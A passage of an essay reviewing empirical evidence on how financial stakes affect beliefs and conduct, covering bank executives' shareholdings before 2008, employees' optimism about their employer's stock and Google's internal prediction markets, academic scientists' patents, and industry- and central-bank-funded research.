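The chief executives had much more to lose than a house. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 95 US banks in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own bank worth $35.6 million, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay. James Cayne of Bear Stearns held $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million.

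Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more money at stake in them tended to have lower share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Economists have traditionally argued that managers look after a company better if they own a lot of it, which would predict the opposite. The study measured each stake by how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. A stake nearly five times as large, which is one standard deviation on their logarithmic scale, went with a return 9.6 percentage points lower. The result was much the same when they left out the investment banks.

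The evidence doesn't show that equity made the chief executives reckless. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each chief's stake as a percentage of the bank, they found no significant link with returns. A stake measured in dollars also grows with the share price, so the banks that had gained most from the boom would tend to have the chiefs with the largest stakes and the shares with the furthest to fall, even if the stakes had no effect on anyone's decisions. Adjusting for the bank's size, its 2006 return and its share price relative to its book value should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it. Neither measure gives any sign that equity made a bank safer.

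Chief executives lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares by the end of 2008, about half of what the shares had been worth two years earlier. The median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of them reported no share sales in those two years. US rules also require executives to report contracts that protect them against a fall in the share price, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz searched for these and found none.

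Most of the bank chiefs could have sold shares. Companies often require a chief executive to hold shares worth three to five times his salary, but the median holding was more than 25 times salary. Keeping shares is still weaker evidence of belief than buying a second home, because a bank chief who sells may look disloyal, alarm investors and face a lawsuit for insider trading.

### What the executives had already taken out

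*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) argued that bank executives' pay rewarded them for risks whose losses came later. It showed that the top five executives at both Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out large sums through cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, before the firms failed. Bhagat and Bolton (2011), in *Bank Executive Compensation and Capital Requirements Reform*, call this view the managerial incentives hypothesis and contrast it with Fahlenbrach and Stulz's conclusion that incentives can't be blamed for the crisis.

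Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides measuring from different dates. For example, an executive might own shares worth $50 million in 2000, sell $80 million worth over the next six years, and still have $200 million worth at the end of 2006 because the price has soared. If the bank then collapses and his shares become worthless, he has lost $200 million since the end of 2006, which is where Fahlenbrach and Stulz start, but he is $30 million ahead since 2000, before counting his bonuses.

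Given the earlier payouts, taking risks may have been profitable for the executives even after the collapse. But the payouts are poor evidence that the executives knew what was coming. Cayne and Fuld together still had almost $2 billion in their own firms at the end of 2006, and it's hard to believe that either would have left his money there if he had expected his firm to fail within two years.

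Heavy selling shortly before the crash would have been a better sign of foresight. In Fahlenbrach and Stulz's data, chief executives sold around 2% of their holdings in a typical quarter of 2007 and 2008, and new grants roughly replaced the shares they sold. In the quarter that ended in September 2008, those who traded sold almost 10% on average, but Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that month, and by then the crisis was obvious even without inside knowledge. A few executives may have foreseen the crisis and sold early, but this would not show up in an average.

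Both sides can be largely right. Bankers' pay encouraged them to make and sell loans that would be safe only if house prices kept rising, and most of them seem to have believed prices would. Cheng and colleagues point out that bad incentives and mistaken beliefs can reinforce each other. A lender who plans to sell the loan will be even less inclined to check the borrower's income if he thinks the house will always be worth more than the debt.

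### A low probability of falling prices

Bankers could have made this mistake even if they understood mortgages. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reviews the scenarios that analysts wrote in 2005. The analysts foresaw large losses on subprime mortgages if house prices fell, but they thought a fall was unlikely.

A forecast of this kind combines an estimate of the losses in each scenario with the scenario's probability. Suppose an analyst thinks that a pool of mortgages will lose 5% of its value if house prices rise and 20% if they fall. If she gives a fall a probability of 5%, her expected loss is 0.95 × 5% plus 0.05 × 20%, or 5.75%. If she gives it 40%, her expected loss is 11%. Someone could check every line of her mortgage model, find no errors and still be badly misled by her forecast, because it depends heavily on the probability of a fall,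 which the model doesn't produce.

If the analysts were biased, I would expect the bias to have most affected their estimates of the probability that house prices would fall nationally. They could compare their estimates of losses with records of past defaults. But national house prices had a long history of rising, so optimists had a respectable argument and little evidence could prove them wrong. On Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people are most likely to believe what suits them under these conditions. The banks' models made optimism easier to defend. Banks had fitted them to a period when house prices in different regions moved largely independently, before the growth of securitised lending gave those regions a common source of credit. The models therefore understated the danger of prices falling everywhere at once.

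Some bankers talked as though there was no danger. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of the insurer AIG told investors it was hard to see a scenario "within any kind of realm of reason" in which AIG would lose a dollar on its mortgage deals. He was speaking for the company, so this may not have been his private estimate.

However, a low probability doesn't prove bias. The bankers' stake may have made them somewhat more confident, but they shared much of their error with people who had no such stake. Cheng and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve meeting in May 2006 at which the chairman, Ben Bernanke, described the cooling of the housing market as healthy, and most other officials expected a manageable slowdown. The stock analysts and the lawyers who didn't work in property also kept buying homes.

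### Whether exposure made the insiders careful

There is no sign that having their own money at stake made bankers more cautious before the 2008 crisis. The managers studied put more of their own money into housing as the bubble grew, and the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did no better than others. A large stake gives people a good reason to avoid a danger they recognise, but it doesn't protect them from one they think is remote, and it may even give them a reason to keep thinking so.

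Owning shares may also encourage a bank's chief executive to take risks that serve shareholders but are too great for everyone else's good. Banks fund themselves mostly with borrowed money, so shareholders keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, while lenders and government deposit insurance bear part of the losses if it fails.

But Fahlenbrach and Stulz could mostly compare chief executives with large stakes to others with even larger ones. A chief executive who owned no shares, collected a bonus each year and had nothing to lose if the bank failed might have been even more reckless.

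## Employees' optimism about their own employer's stock

Ordinary employees also often invest their retirement savings in their employer's stock. In the United States, many companies offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account in which employees choose among several investments, often including the company's own shares. When Enron collapsed in 2001, its workers lost much of their retirement savings because they held Enron shares in these accounts. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005) list WorldCom, Global Crossing, Polaroid, Kmart, Lucent and Providian among the companies whose workers had similar losses.

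Three claims are easily confused: that employees are too optimistic about their employer, that owning its shares makes them too optimistic, and that their optimism extends to judging whether the company's products are safe. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Retirement savings in company stock

Benartzi (2001), in *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock*, found that employees in large retirement plans put about a quarter of the contributions they controlled into company stock. The figure was 10.4% at companies whose stock had done worst over the previous ten years and 39.7% at those whose stock had done best. These choices didn't predict the stock's later returns, so employees seem to have expected past returns to continue rather than acted on inside knowledge.

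Employees also underestimated the risk. In a survey that Benartzi reported, only about 16% of respondents thought their company's stock was riskier than the overall stock market. A single company's stock is nearly always riskier, because across the market some companies' gains can offset other companies' losses.

Suppose that over ten years a share has an even chance of tripling or becoming worthless. An employee who holds $100,000 of it will end up with $150,000 on average, but half the time she will have nothing. If she instead splits the money equally between ten such companies whose shares move independently, her average is still $150,000, but she loses money only if at least seven of the ten fail, which happens about 17% of the time. She loses everything about once in a thousand times. The single share is much riskier, with no higher average return. Real shares tend to rise and fall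 together, so diversification helps less than in this example. But an employee has another reason to diversify, because she may lose her job when her company's shares collapse.

For these reasons, someone with no special opinion of her employer should hold less of its stock than an outsider would. Large holdings therefore suggest optimism, although plan design explains some of them. NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003) reports that employees hold much less company stock when the plan offers more alternatives, as if many divided their money equally among the options. An employee who did so would put 25% into company stock in a plan with four options and 10% in a plan with ten. Employers may also make their own contributions in shares, which employees mostly keep.

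Plan design can't easily explain why employees favoured shares that had already risen. *Employees' Investment Decisions About Company Stock* (2004), which covers 94,191 plan participants, confirmed that high past returns led people to put more of their new savings into company stock. But the same people tended to move their existing savings out of company stock after it had risen. Some of them apparently thought it was time to take profits, which doesn't fit a simple story of growing enthusiasm.

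### Employees who know more than the market

Employees sometimes have good reason to buy their employer's stock. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, studied stock purchase plans, which let staff buy shares through payroll deductions, usually at a discount. At companies where employees below executive level bought more, the shares tended to do better afterwards.

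This seems to contradict Benartzi, but the two findings concern different decisions. Employees have to sign up for a purchase plan and decide how much to spend, while many set their retirement contributions once and forget about them. Purchases are therefore more likely than contributions to reflect what employees have recently seen at work.

Employees can also be both informed and too optimistic. Suppose staff everywhere expect their company's shares to return five percentage points more than they will. At one company they expect 15% and get 10%, and at another they expect 7% and get 2%. An outsider would still earn more by buying shares in the company with the more optimistic staff. Babenko and Sen's result therefore shows that employees' enthusiasm contains information about returns, but it doesn't show that their expectations are accurate.

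### Bets on Google's deadlines

Retirement accounts reveal employees' beliefs only indirectly. Some companies have run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on what will happen at work, which let researchers compare employees' expectations directly with outcomes. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and Firm X, an unnamed basic-materials conglomerate.

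Google's markets were open to all its employees and mostly concerned the company's quarterly goals, such as whether a product would launch on time or how many people would use Gmail. Employees traded securities that paid one unit of play money if an outcome occurred and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.70 meant that traders collectively gave the outcome a probability of about 70%. Each quarter, traders exchanged their play money for raffle tickets, with $10,000 in prizes, or roughly $25 to $100 per active trader. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,465 people made more than 70,000 trades.

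A 2013 draft of the paper gives detailed results. On average, traders priced the best outcome for Google about 10 percentage points too high, after adjustment for a separate tendency to overprice whatever looked likely. The size of the bias depended heavily on the topic:

| Topic of the market | Number of markets | Overpricing of the best outcome for Google, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
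|---|---|---|
| Finishing projects on time | 38 | 24 (11 to 37) |
| Product quality | 22 | 9 (-8 to 25) |
| Demand for Google's products | 51 | 4 (-5 to 13) |
| News from outside Google | 42 | -11 (-21 to -1) |
| All topics | 157 | 10 (2 to 18) |

Google's employees greatly overestimated their colleagues' ability to meet deadlines, but they underestimated the chance of outside news that would be good for Google. Despite the bias, the markets' forecasts of demand had 27% less squared error than forecasts derived from the product managers' own estimates. Traders could also be harsh. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, and a manager joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" in the betting.

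The evidence from Ford and Firm X is less helpful. The draft reports optimism at Ford about which new car features focus groups would like, but the abstract of the published paper mentions optimism only at Google. At Ford, betting on a good outcome always meant buying, so employees who just preferred buying to selling would have looked like optimists. Firm X's markets showed almost no bias, but they covered outside events such as unemployment and the price of spandex in China, so we can't tell whether its employees were realistic about their own company.

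### Who was optimistic, and whether it faded

New employees at Google bet more optimistically than those who had been there longer. Google advised teams to set goals they would meet about 65% of the time, and people hired straight from university may have mistaken these targets for forecasts. Friends of a project's staff were also more optimistic about the project. The estimate for the staff themselves was similar but less precise, so it could be due to chance.

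Some of this optimism may have been strategic. Prices appeared on the home page of the company's internal website, where managers could see them, and a team could make its project look more on track by betting that it would meet its deadline, while risking little. That would help explain why the bias was largest for outcomes under employees' control. But a team's friends had less to gain from this, and new employees had no obvious reason to manipulate prices more than others did, so at least part of the optimism was probably sincere.

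The bias was about 21 percentage points at the start of the period and had disappeared by the end, but individual employees may not have become more realistic. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people who had made more trades weren't significantly less optimistic than others. Those who had made more profitable trades were significantly less optimistic, and they were also more likely to keep trading, while unsuccessful traders dropped out. The market could therefore have become accurate even if the people who left were as optimistic as ever. Most workplaces have no similar way to give less weight to employees whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong.

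Optimism also rose and fell with Google's share price. After a 2% rise, about a typical daily movement, traders priced good outcomes 3 to 4 percentage points higher than on an average day. The effect disappeared within a day or two. A change of mood explains this better than news that made Google's goals easier to reach, because after such news the prices of those outcomes should have stayed higher.

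Together, the retirement accounts and the Google markets are good evidence that employees are often too optimistic about their employer. This is clearest in their predictions of whether colleagues will meet deadlines, but the evidence on beliefs comes largely from one fast-growing company in the 2000s.

### Options as pay for optimists

If employees overrate their company's shares, the company can save money by paying them in equity. Oyer and Schaefer (2005), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, doubted that companies give options to ordinary staff to make them work harder, since one employee among thousands can hardly affect the share price. They thought it more likely that options help retain staff and attract people who are optimistic about the company. Suppose a package of options would cost $10,000 on the open market, but an optimistic recruit values it at $15,000.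 If she accepts a salary $12,000 lower in exchange, the company saves $2,000, and she thinks she has gained $3,000.

Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation*, pointed out a flaw in this reasoning. An optimist can buy shares in her employer on the stock market, so she has no reason to give up $12,000 of salary for equity that she could buy for $10,000. The company therefore profits from her optimism only if its shares are overpriced or if employees prefer its options to anything they can buy themselves. Bergman and Jenter did find that companies gave options widely when their employees were likely to be excessively optimistic and to prefer options to traded shares. Outsiders usually can't easily buy shares in a private company, such as an AI start-up, so an optimist who works there may give up more salary for equity than she would at a public company.

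Equity pay also selects for optimists. *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, reports that Google's head of human resources wrote that the company used the trade-off between salary and stock to screen applicants. Google reasoned that only risk-seeking, entrepreneurial people would accept a pay cut of $20,000, $50,000 or even $100,000. Employees hired this way would think more highly of the company than outsiders do, even if owning the shares had no effect on their opinions.

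### Indian investors who won shares by lottery

A lottery removes this kind of selection. When too many small investors applied for shares in an Indian company's initial public offering, a lottery decided who received them. Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2018), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, compared winners with losers among 1.5 million such investors. Both groups had wanted the shares, and once trading began, losers could buy them at the same price at which winners could sell. If people held shares only because they wanted them at that price, the two groups should soon have held them at similar rates.

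About a month after trading began, roughly 60% of the winners held the shares, compared with about 1% of the losers. The gap was still there after two years. Neglect can't fully explain it, because frequent traders showed it too. The gap was smaller among investors with more experience of such share sales, but even in that group, winners were much more likely to keep the shares than losers were to buy them.

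Winning shares by chance clearly changed what people did, but the study didn't measure whether it changed what they believed. A winner might have come to think more highly of the company, or she might have disliked parting with something she owned. People often ask more to give up a possession than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. The result makes unsold shares weaker evidence of what their owners believe. The bank chiefs who kept their stock before 2008 may have been confident, but people also keep shares they wouldn't have bought.

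The lottery winners also didn't work for the companies and usually received only small amounts of stock. Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied actual employees, at Google. When the share price rose, employees with larger grants of stock and options became more satisfied with their jobs than those with smaller grants. Employees with larger grants didn't react more to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test gave no evidence that Google had given larger grants to moodier people. This suggests that the grants themselves made employees more sensitive to the share price. But the effect on satisfaction was tiny, about 0.01 standard deviations for an employee with average grants on a day when the price rose by a typical amount. Google also didn't assign grants at random, and job satisfaction isn't a forecast.

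It is therefore plausible that owning shares makes employees optimistic about their employer, but there is little direct evidence for it. Experiments that randomly gave people shares and then asked about their political views come closer to measuring beliefs, though not beliefs about an employer.

### From the share price to product safety

There is hardly any evidence on whether employees' optimism extends to the safety of their company's products. The nearest test is Google's 22 markets on product quality, where traders may have overpriced good outcomes by 9 points. The confidence interval includes both zero bias and a bias as large as the one for deadlines. These markets covered matters such as sound-quality ratings for Google Talk, a calling and messaging service, and employees would learn the results within months. A rare but serious danger might not appear for years. Without that feedback,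 optimism could last longer, and unsuccessful forecasters would have no losses to drive them out of the market.

Employees who are optimistic about their company don't necessarily judge everything it does generously. On days when Google's shares rose, Google employees gave lower ratings to colleagues' ideas and to job applicants, even though they were more satisfied with their jobs and more optimistic about the company's goals. The effects were small, but they were the opposite of what one would expect if good feelings about the company spread to every judgment. An engineer might be overconfident about launching on time and still be strict about faults in the product.

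The results on deadlines could also matter for safety, because a team that expects to finish early may leave too little time for testing. Managers may prefer not to hear pessimistic forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for internal markets to be shut down or restricted after the markets had forecast problems with projects, one of which later became a well-known debacle.

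## University scientists with patents and startup shares

University scientists can have a financial stake in their own discoveries. In the United States, the university usually owns the patent, and the inventor typically receives about 40% of the licensing revenue. Some inventors also start a company and own part of it, as James Wilson did with Genovo. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) reports a 2004 survey of academic biomedical researchers. In the main sample, 18% had some licensing income, 5% had received more than $50,000 in total, and 8% had a startup that used their invention.

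Owning patents or startup shares could make scientists more secretive, change what they study, or bias their conclusions. The strongest evidence is for a change in what they study, though the change seems modest. Surveys also link commercial ties to secrecy, but they can't easily separate the influence of money from ordinary rivalry between scientists. There is much less evidence on whether these stakes bias conclusions.

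### Delayed results and refused requests

Scientists who want a patent have a reason to keep quiet, because in many countries they can lose patent rights if they publish a discovery before applying. *"Open science" meets commercial realities*, an interview study of synthetic biologists in Australia, describes a researcher whose university's commercialisation office wanted his group to "say nothing" until the patent application had reached a certain stage. Some of the scientists interviewed ignored or bypassed their commercialisation offices.

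In 1994 and 1995, Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino surveyed 2,052 life scientists at the 50 US universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Of those with research funding from industry, 14.5% said their work had produced trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without.

Blumenthal's team published further results on withholding in 1997, and slides by Krimsky (2018), a critic of commercial influence on universities, give some of the figures. Of the 410 scientists who said they had held back results, 28% (about 115) had done so to delay the publication of undesired results. This filters the evidence in the same way as a drug company's failure to publish a negative trial. But the scientists may have disliked the results for contradicting a favourite theory, not for threatening anyone's income.

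A later survey, led by Eric Campbell, covered 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002), 47% of the geneticists who had asked colleagues for data or materials behind published findings had been refused at least once in three years. The share of requests refused was much lower, at about 10% according to Walsh and colleagues. At that rate, a geneticist who made six requests would have a 47% chance of at least one refusal.

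HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* describes another analysis by Blumenthal, apparently of the same survey, in which 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists said they had withheld data. Those who had were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding.

Scientists seem to report other people's refusals more readily than their own. In Walsh and colleagues' survey, academics said that 18% of their requests to other academics had failed, but that they had failed to fulfil only 6% of the requests they received. In *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 23.0% of trainee scientists said that someone had refused them data or materials behind published research, while 7.9% said they had refused someone else. Scientists may forget the requests they ignored, or not count silence as a refusal. Surveys that ask scientists about their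 own withholding therefore probably underestimate it, and their estimates of the effect of commercial ties will be wrong if scientists with such ties are more or less candid than others.

### Rivalry, effort and commercial interests

Walsh and colleagues found little sign that patents stopped scientists from using one another's discoveries, as critics of academic patenting had feared. Of 381 academics, only 32 thought they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent in the previous two years, and none had abandoned a project because of the patent. Physical materials such as cell lines were harder to get, but a patent on the material didn't make a refusal more likely. Refusals by other academics led to about one abandoned project a year for every ten researchers.

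A January 2007 draft of the paper estimates that scientists refused 8% more requests for each additional laboratory competing to publish first, and 4% more for each additional request per $100,000 of laboratory funding. Scientists who had done business with their inventions refused 1% more requests than those who hadn't. Since the average scientist refused about one request in two years, this difference amounts to about one extra refusal per hundred such scientists over two years.

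The category was broad, so this result doesn't show that money is almost irrelevant. It included founders and people with products on the market, but also people who had only negotiated over the rights to an invention, so a large effect among founders could disappear in the average. The measure also covers only refusals to share, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect on delays in publishing. A founder can also protect her company by withholding a cell line, whether or not it is patented. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, conclude that academics exclude others more easily through secrecy or by not sharing materials than through patents.

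Company scientists, whose employers depend on secrecy, failed to fulfil 33% of academics' requests, nearly twice the rate for university scientists. When suppliers asked for a formal agreement, company suppliers wanted to restrict what the recipient could publish in 58% of cases, compared with 18% for university suppliers. Companies differ from universities in many ways, so these differences can't show how owning shares would affect a professor, but they suggest that commercial interests matter more than the 1% figure implies.

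Researchers who had refused a request said they did so mainly because of the cost and effort, and that commercial concerns played little part. Walsh and colleagues put more weight on their statistical estimates, because people tend to overstate their more respectable motives.

### More papers and more commercial topics

Blumenthal and colleagues also asked whether scientists had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing research topics. Among those with industry funding, 35% said they had, compared with 14% of the others. But the funded scientists may have had commercial interests before companies chose to fund them. In Walsh and colleagues' survey, only 8% said commercial potential was more than moderately important in choosing their latest major project, while 97% said this of scientific importance. Among the 37 who worked on drugs and other therapies, about 20% said this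 of commercial potential.

In *The Impact of Academic Patenting on the Rate, Quality and Direction*, Azoulay, Ding and Stuart (2009) studied the career records of 3,862 academic life scientists between 1968 and 1999, instead of asking them about their motives. Of these scientists, 473 patented something. They were already more productive than their colleagues before they patented, so a simple comparison would have attributed this earlier difference to patenting.

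To deal with this, they estimated each scientist's chance of patenting in a given year from earlier papers, field, university, past work with companies and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to scientists whose decision to patent or not was unlikely given their records. Suppose 40 of 100 highly productive scientists patent, and 10 of 100 less productive ones do. If each patenter counts 2.5 times in the first group and 10 times in the second, both groups of patenters count as 100 people. Scientists who didn't patent are weighted in the same way, so each of their groups also counts as 100. The patenters and non-patenters then contain the same mix of highly productive and less productive scientists.

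Azoulay and colleagues' 2006 draft gives these estimates for scientists who had begun to patent, compared with similar scientists who hadn't:

| What they measured | Difference after a scientist began to patent |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 27% more |
| Average impact factor (citation rate) of the journals | About 5% higher |
| Share of papers with a co-author at a company | 29% higher |
| Resemblance of paper titles to those of scientists who patent | 9% higher |
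| Share of company authors in the journals they published in | 4% higher |

Without the weights, the difference in papers per year was 48%, so almost half of it reflected other differences between scientists who patent and those who don't. The 29% increase is relative, so a scientist who wrote 10% of her papers with company researchers would now write about 13% with them.

All three measures of commercial direction rose, but money may not have caused the change. Scientists tended to apply for a patent just after a year of unusually many publications, and their topics became more commercial at about the same time. Azoulay and colleagues think patents and papers often come from the same discovery. Someone who finds a promising drug target has good scientific reasons to keep studying it, and will probably meet company researchers interested in it too. The weights adjust for a scientist's earlier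 publications, but they can't adjust for a breakthrough that wasn't yet visible in her record.

The study also doesn't show whether the patenters' papers were accurate. It measured quality by the journal and the scientist's place in the author list, and a paper that overstates an invention's promise can still appear in a good journal.

### Norway's change in ownership

Until 2003, university researchers in Norway owned the full rights to their inventions, an arrangement known as the professor's privilege. A legal reform then gave universities the majority of those rights, as is typical in the United States. Because the reform reduced researchers' stakes regardless of what they thought of their inventions, it works as a natural experiment.

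*University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege* (Hvide and Jones, 2018) found that university researchers started companies and patented about half as often after the reform. Measures of the quality of their startups and patents fell too. Jones told the American Economic Association that most answers in a survey of the researchers amounted to "you took away most of my rights".

Researchers lost more than half of their share, and their commercial activity fell by half. This response was much steeper than in the prescribing data, where a payment about 150 times as large raised a doctor's prescribing by a similar percentage. But starting a company is a deliberate choice that requires large personal sacrifices, so a researcher could respond to the lower reward without changing her opinions. The reform also took away some control, and some researchers may have given up commercial work because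 they didn't want to deal with the university.

Hvide and Jones's results show that the size of the stake affects how much commercial work scientists do. They don't show that researchers changed topics, since some may have made the same discoveries and left them unpatented. Together with the shift in patenters' papers, the results make the evidence that stakes affect the direction of research more convincing than the evidence that they affect secrecy, which comes only from surveys.

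### Opinions on calcium-channel blockers

In the mid-1990s, medical researchers disagreed about whether calcium-channel blockers, a class of heart and blood-pressure drugs, were safe. For *Conflict-of-Interest in the Debate over Calcium-Channel Antagonists* (1998), Stelfox and colleagues collected articles on the dispute published between March 1995 and September 1996 (70 of them, according to Times Higher Education). They classified each article's position on the drugs as supportive, neutral or critical and asked the authors about their financial relationships with drug companies.

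Of the supportive authors, 96% had a financial relationship with a maker of these drugs, compared with 60% of the neutral authors and 37% of the critics. This doesn't mean that nearly everyone with a tie supported the drugs. If each camp had 30 authors, about 58 of the 90 would have ties, and only half of them would be supporters. Only one of the 32 authors without ties would be a supporter.

This gap is very large, and the experts disagreed about the drugs' safety, so motivated reasoning could easily have influenced their views. But selection could also explain the gap, because the makers may have formed ties with experts who already favoured the drugs. The study doesn't show whether the ties or the opinions came first. Even among the critics, more than a third had ties to the makers.

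The ties also may not have been specific to these drugs. When Stelfox and colleagues counted relationships with any drug company, they found them among 100% of supporters, 67% of neutral authors and 43% of critics. This pattern is so similar that it could reflect a general difference between doctors who work with industry and those who don't. The percentages combine all kinds of financial relationship, so we can't tell from them whether shares have a different effect from fees.

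### Founders' judgments of their own inventions

None of these studies measures whether scientists who own startup shares judge their own inventions too favourably. Stelfox and colleagues examined opinions, but not those of founders. The two studies of inventors, by Azoulay and colleagues and by Hvide and Jones, did not examine the inventors' conclusions. The Gelsinger case involved a founder with a large stake, but it can't show what he would have decided without one.

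For a long time, published papers rarely disclosed their authors' financial interests. *Studies Call Attention To Ethics Of Industry Support*, in The Scientist, describes a 1996 analysis by Krimsky in which 34% of the articles had a first or last author from a university who had a financial interest in the research, and almost none of the articles mentioned it. Disclosure rules have since made such interests easier to find, and some universities limit the equity an investigator can hold.

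Founders are also hard to study because, like Wilson, they have usually staked both their reputation and their money on the invention. The Norwegian reform could help to separate the two motives, because it reduced researchers' financial stakes in their inventions without changing who had invented them. Researchers could compare how favourably university scientists wrote about their own inventions before and after 2003, relative to independent tests of the same inventions. If the scientists' claims became more cautious once they owned less, that would be good evidence that the money had biased their conclusions. The reform also changed which inventions scientists chose to patent, so the comparison would have to include the ones they didn't patent.

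## Research by institutions with an interest in the answer: passive smoking, food and central banks

A researcher who owns no patents or shares may still work for, or take money from, an institution that benefits from a particular answer. Tobacco companies wanted research to find passive smoking harmless, and central banks would like research to find that their policies worked. Researchers' conclusions favour the institution much more in some fields than in others.

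### Reviews of passive smoking

In a 1998 *JAMA* study, Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles, published from 1980 to 1995, on whether passive smoking damages health. Two trained assessors scored the quality of each article without knowing who had written it or what the study was testing. The assessors and one of the researchers also classified each article's conclusion as "harmful" or "not harmful". Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they were known to have received its money or taken part in activities it sponsored.

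Affiliated authors wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Affiliated authors were thus about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio was 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The quality of a review didn't predict its conclusion.

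The odds ratio of 88 is a poor guide to ordinary conflicts of interest, because the tobacco companies were running a campaign. In 2006, a US federal judge ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking, including the dangers of second-hand smoke. They paid for symposia on passive smoking, and their lawyers helped choose which research to fund. If a company seeks out scientists who already doubt that its product is harmful, the odds ratio mainly measures how well it finds them, and could reach 88 even if the money changed no one's mind.

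Motivated reasoning alone is also unlikely to explain a figure of 94%. Kunda argues that strong evidence limits what people can persuade themselves of, and the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1986 that passive smoking causes lung cancer. Near-unanimity against that conclusion seems more likely to reflect selective recruitment or deliberate advocacy than honest scientists gradually persuading themselves of a convenient answer.

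### Food companies and nutrition studies

Bero also worked on a review of food research, which found a much smaller difference. *Association of industry sponsorship with outcomes of nutrition studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) reported that industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions favourable to the sponsor 1.31 times as often as other studies. The 95% confidence interval was 0.99 to 1.72, so the difference could be due to chance. Only 12 of the 775 reports examined for the review met its criteria, according to Healio (2016), and not all of those looked at conclusions.

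The food result is weak because there is little evidence, not because the estimated effect is small. Cochrane's risk ratio for drug and device studies was 1.34, almost the same as the food estimate, but with a much narrower interval. The press releases differed more than the estimates did. The University of Sydney's *full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) said the food results "suggest – but cannot establish" that sponsored studies favour the industry, while Bero called the drug review "definitive evidence" of bias the following year.

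Food studies also vary widely around their average. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturers had funded the work. If half of the independent papers were favourable, 80% to 89% of the funded ones would be, or 1.6 to 1.8 times the share. Among the 35 studies that tested an intervention, such as trials, none of the 16 funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19. Chance would produce a split that extreme less than 1% of the time.

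In contrast, *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others, mostly because of research on grains. Perhaps the effect is larger for products suspected of being unhealthy, like sugary drinks, because their makers have more to lose from a bad result.

Food companies can also influence which questions researchers ask. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% of them examined lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% examined highly processed food. Even if every project were accurate, the public would still hear more about exercise than about highly processed food. How much the sponsors contributed to this imbalance depends on what other funders were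 supporting at the time.

### Central bankers on their own bond buying

After the 2008 crisis, central banks created money to buy bonds on a huge scale, a policy called quantitative easing (QE). They hoped to lower long-term interest rates, which would encourage spending and stop inflation from falling too far. Much of the research on whether QE worked comes from the central banks themselves. The findings affect the banks' reputations and might affect their economists' promotions, although the economists aren't paid according to what they find.

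In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) gathered 54 studies of quantitative easing (QE) in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. Of the studies' 116 authors, 60% worked mainly for a central bank.

| Estimated effect of QE | Papers with a central bank author | Papers by academics only |
|---|---|---|
| Peak increase in output, average (median) | 1.75% (1.53%) | 1.00% (1.00%) |
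| Peak increase in prices, average (median) | 1.79% (1.17%) | 0.54% (0.40%) |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on output | 100% | 50% |
| Share finding a statistically significant effect on prices | 89% | 75% |

Fabo and colleagues then adjusted for the country and for the number and experience of each paper's authors. Papers written entirely by central bankers reported a peak effect on output 0.72 percentage points higher than papers written entirely by academics, but this gap is only borderline significant. For prices, the gap was 1.28 points and clearly significant. Central bankers also described their results in more positive language.

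Central bankers might study more successful programmes, which would explain some of the gap. Fabo and colleagues therefore compared papers on the same programme, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. Central bankers' estimates were still higher in all 36 versions of the calculation, but the difference was statistically significant in only 17 of them, down from 25.

### Promotions, managers and the Bundesbank

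To test whether reporting larger effects on output helped central bankers' careers, Fabo and colleagues converted their job titles to a six-point scale and tracked each author's rank after the paper came out. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with an extra 0.6 of a rank, slightly more than half the step from economist to senior economist.

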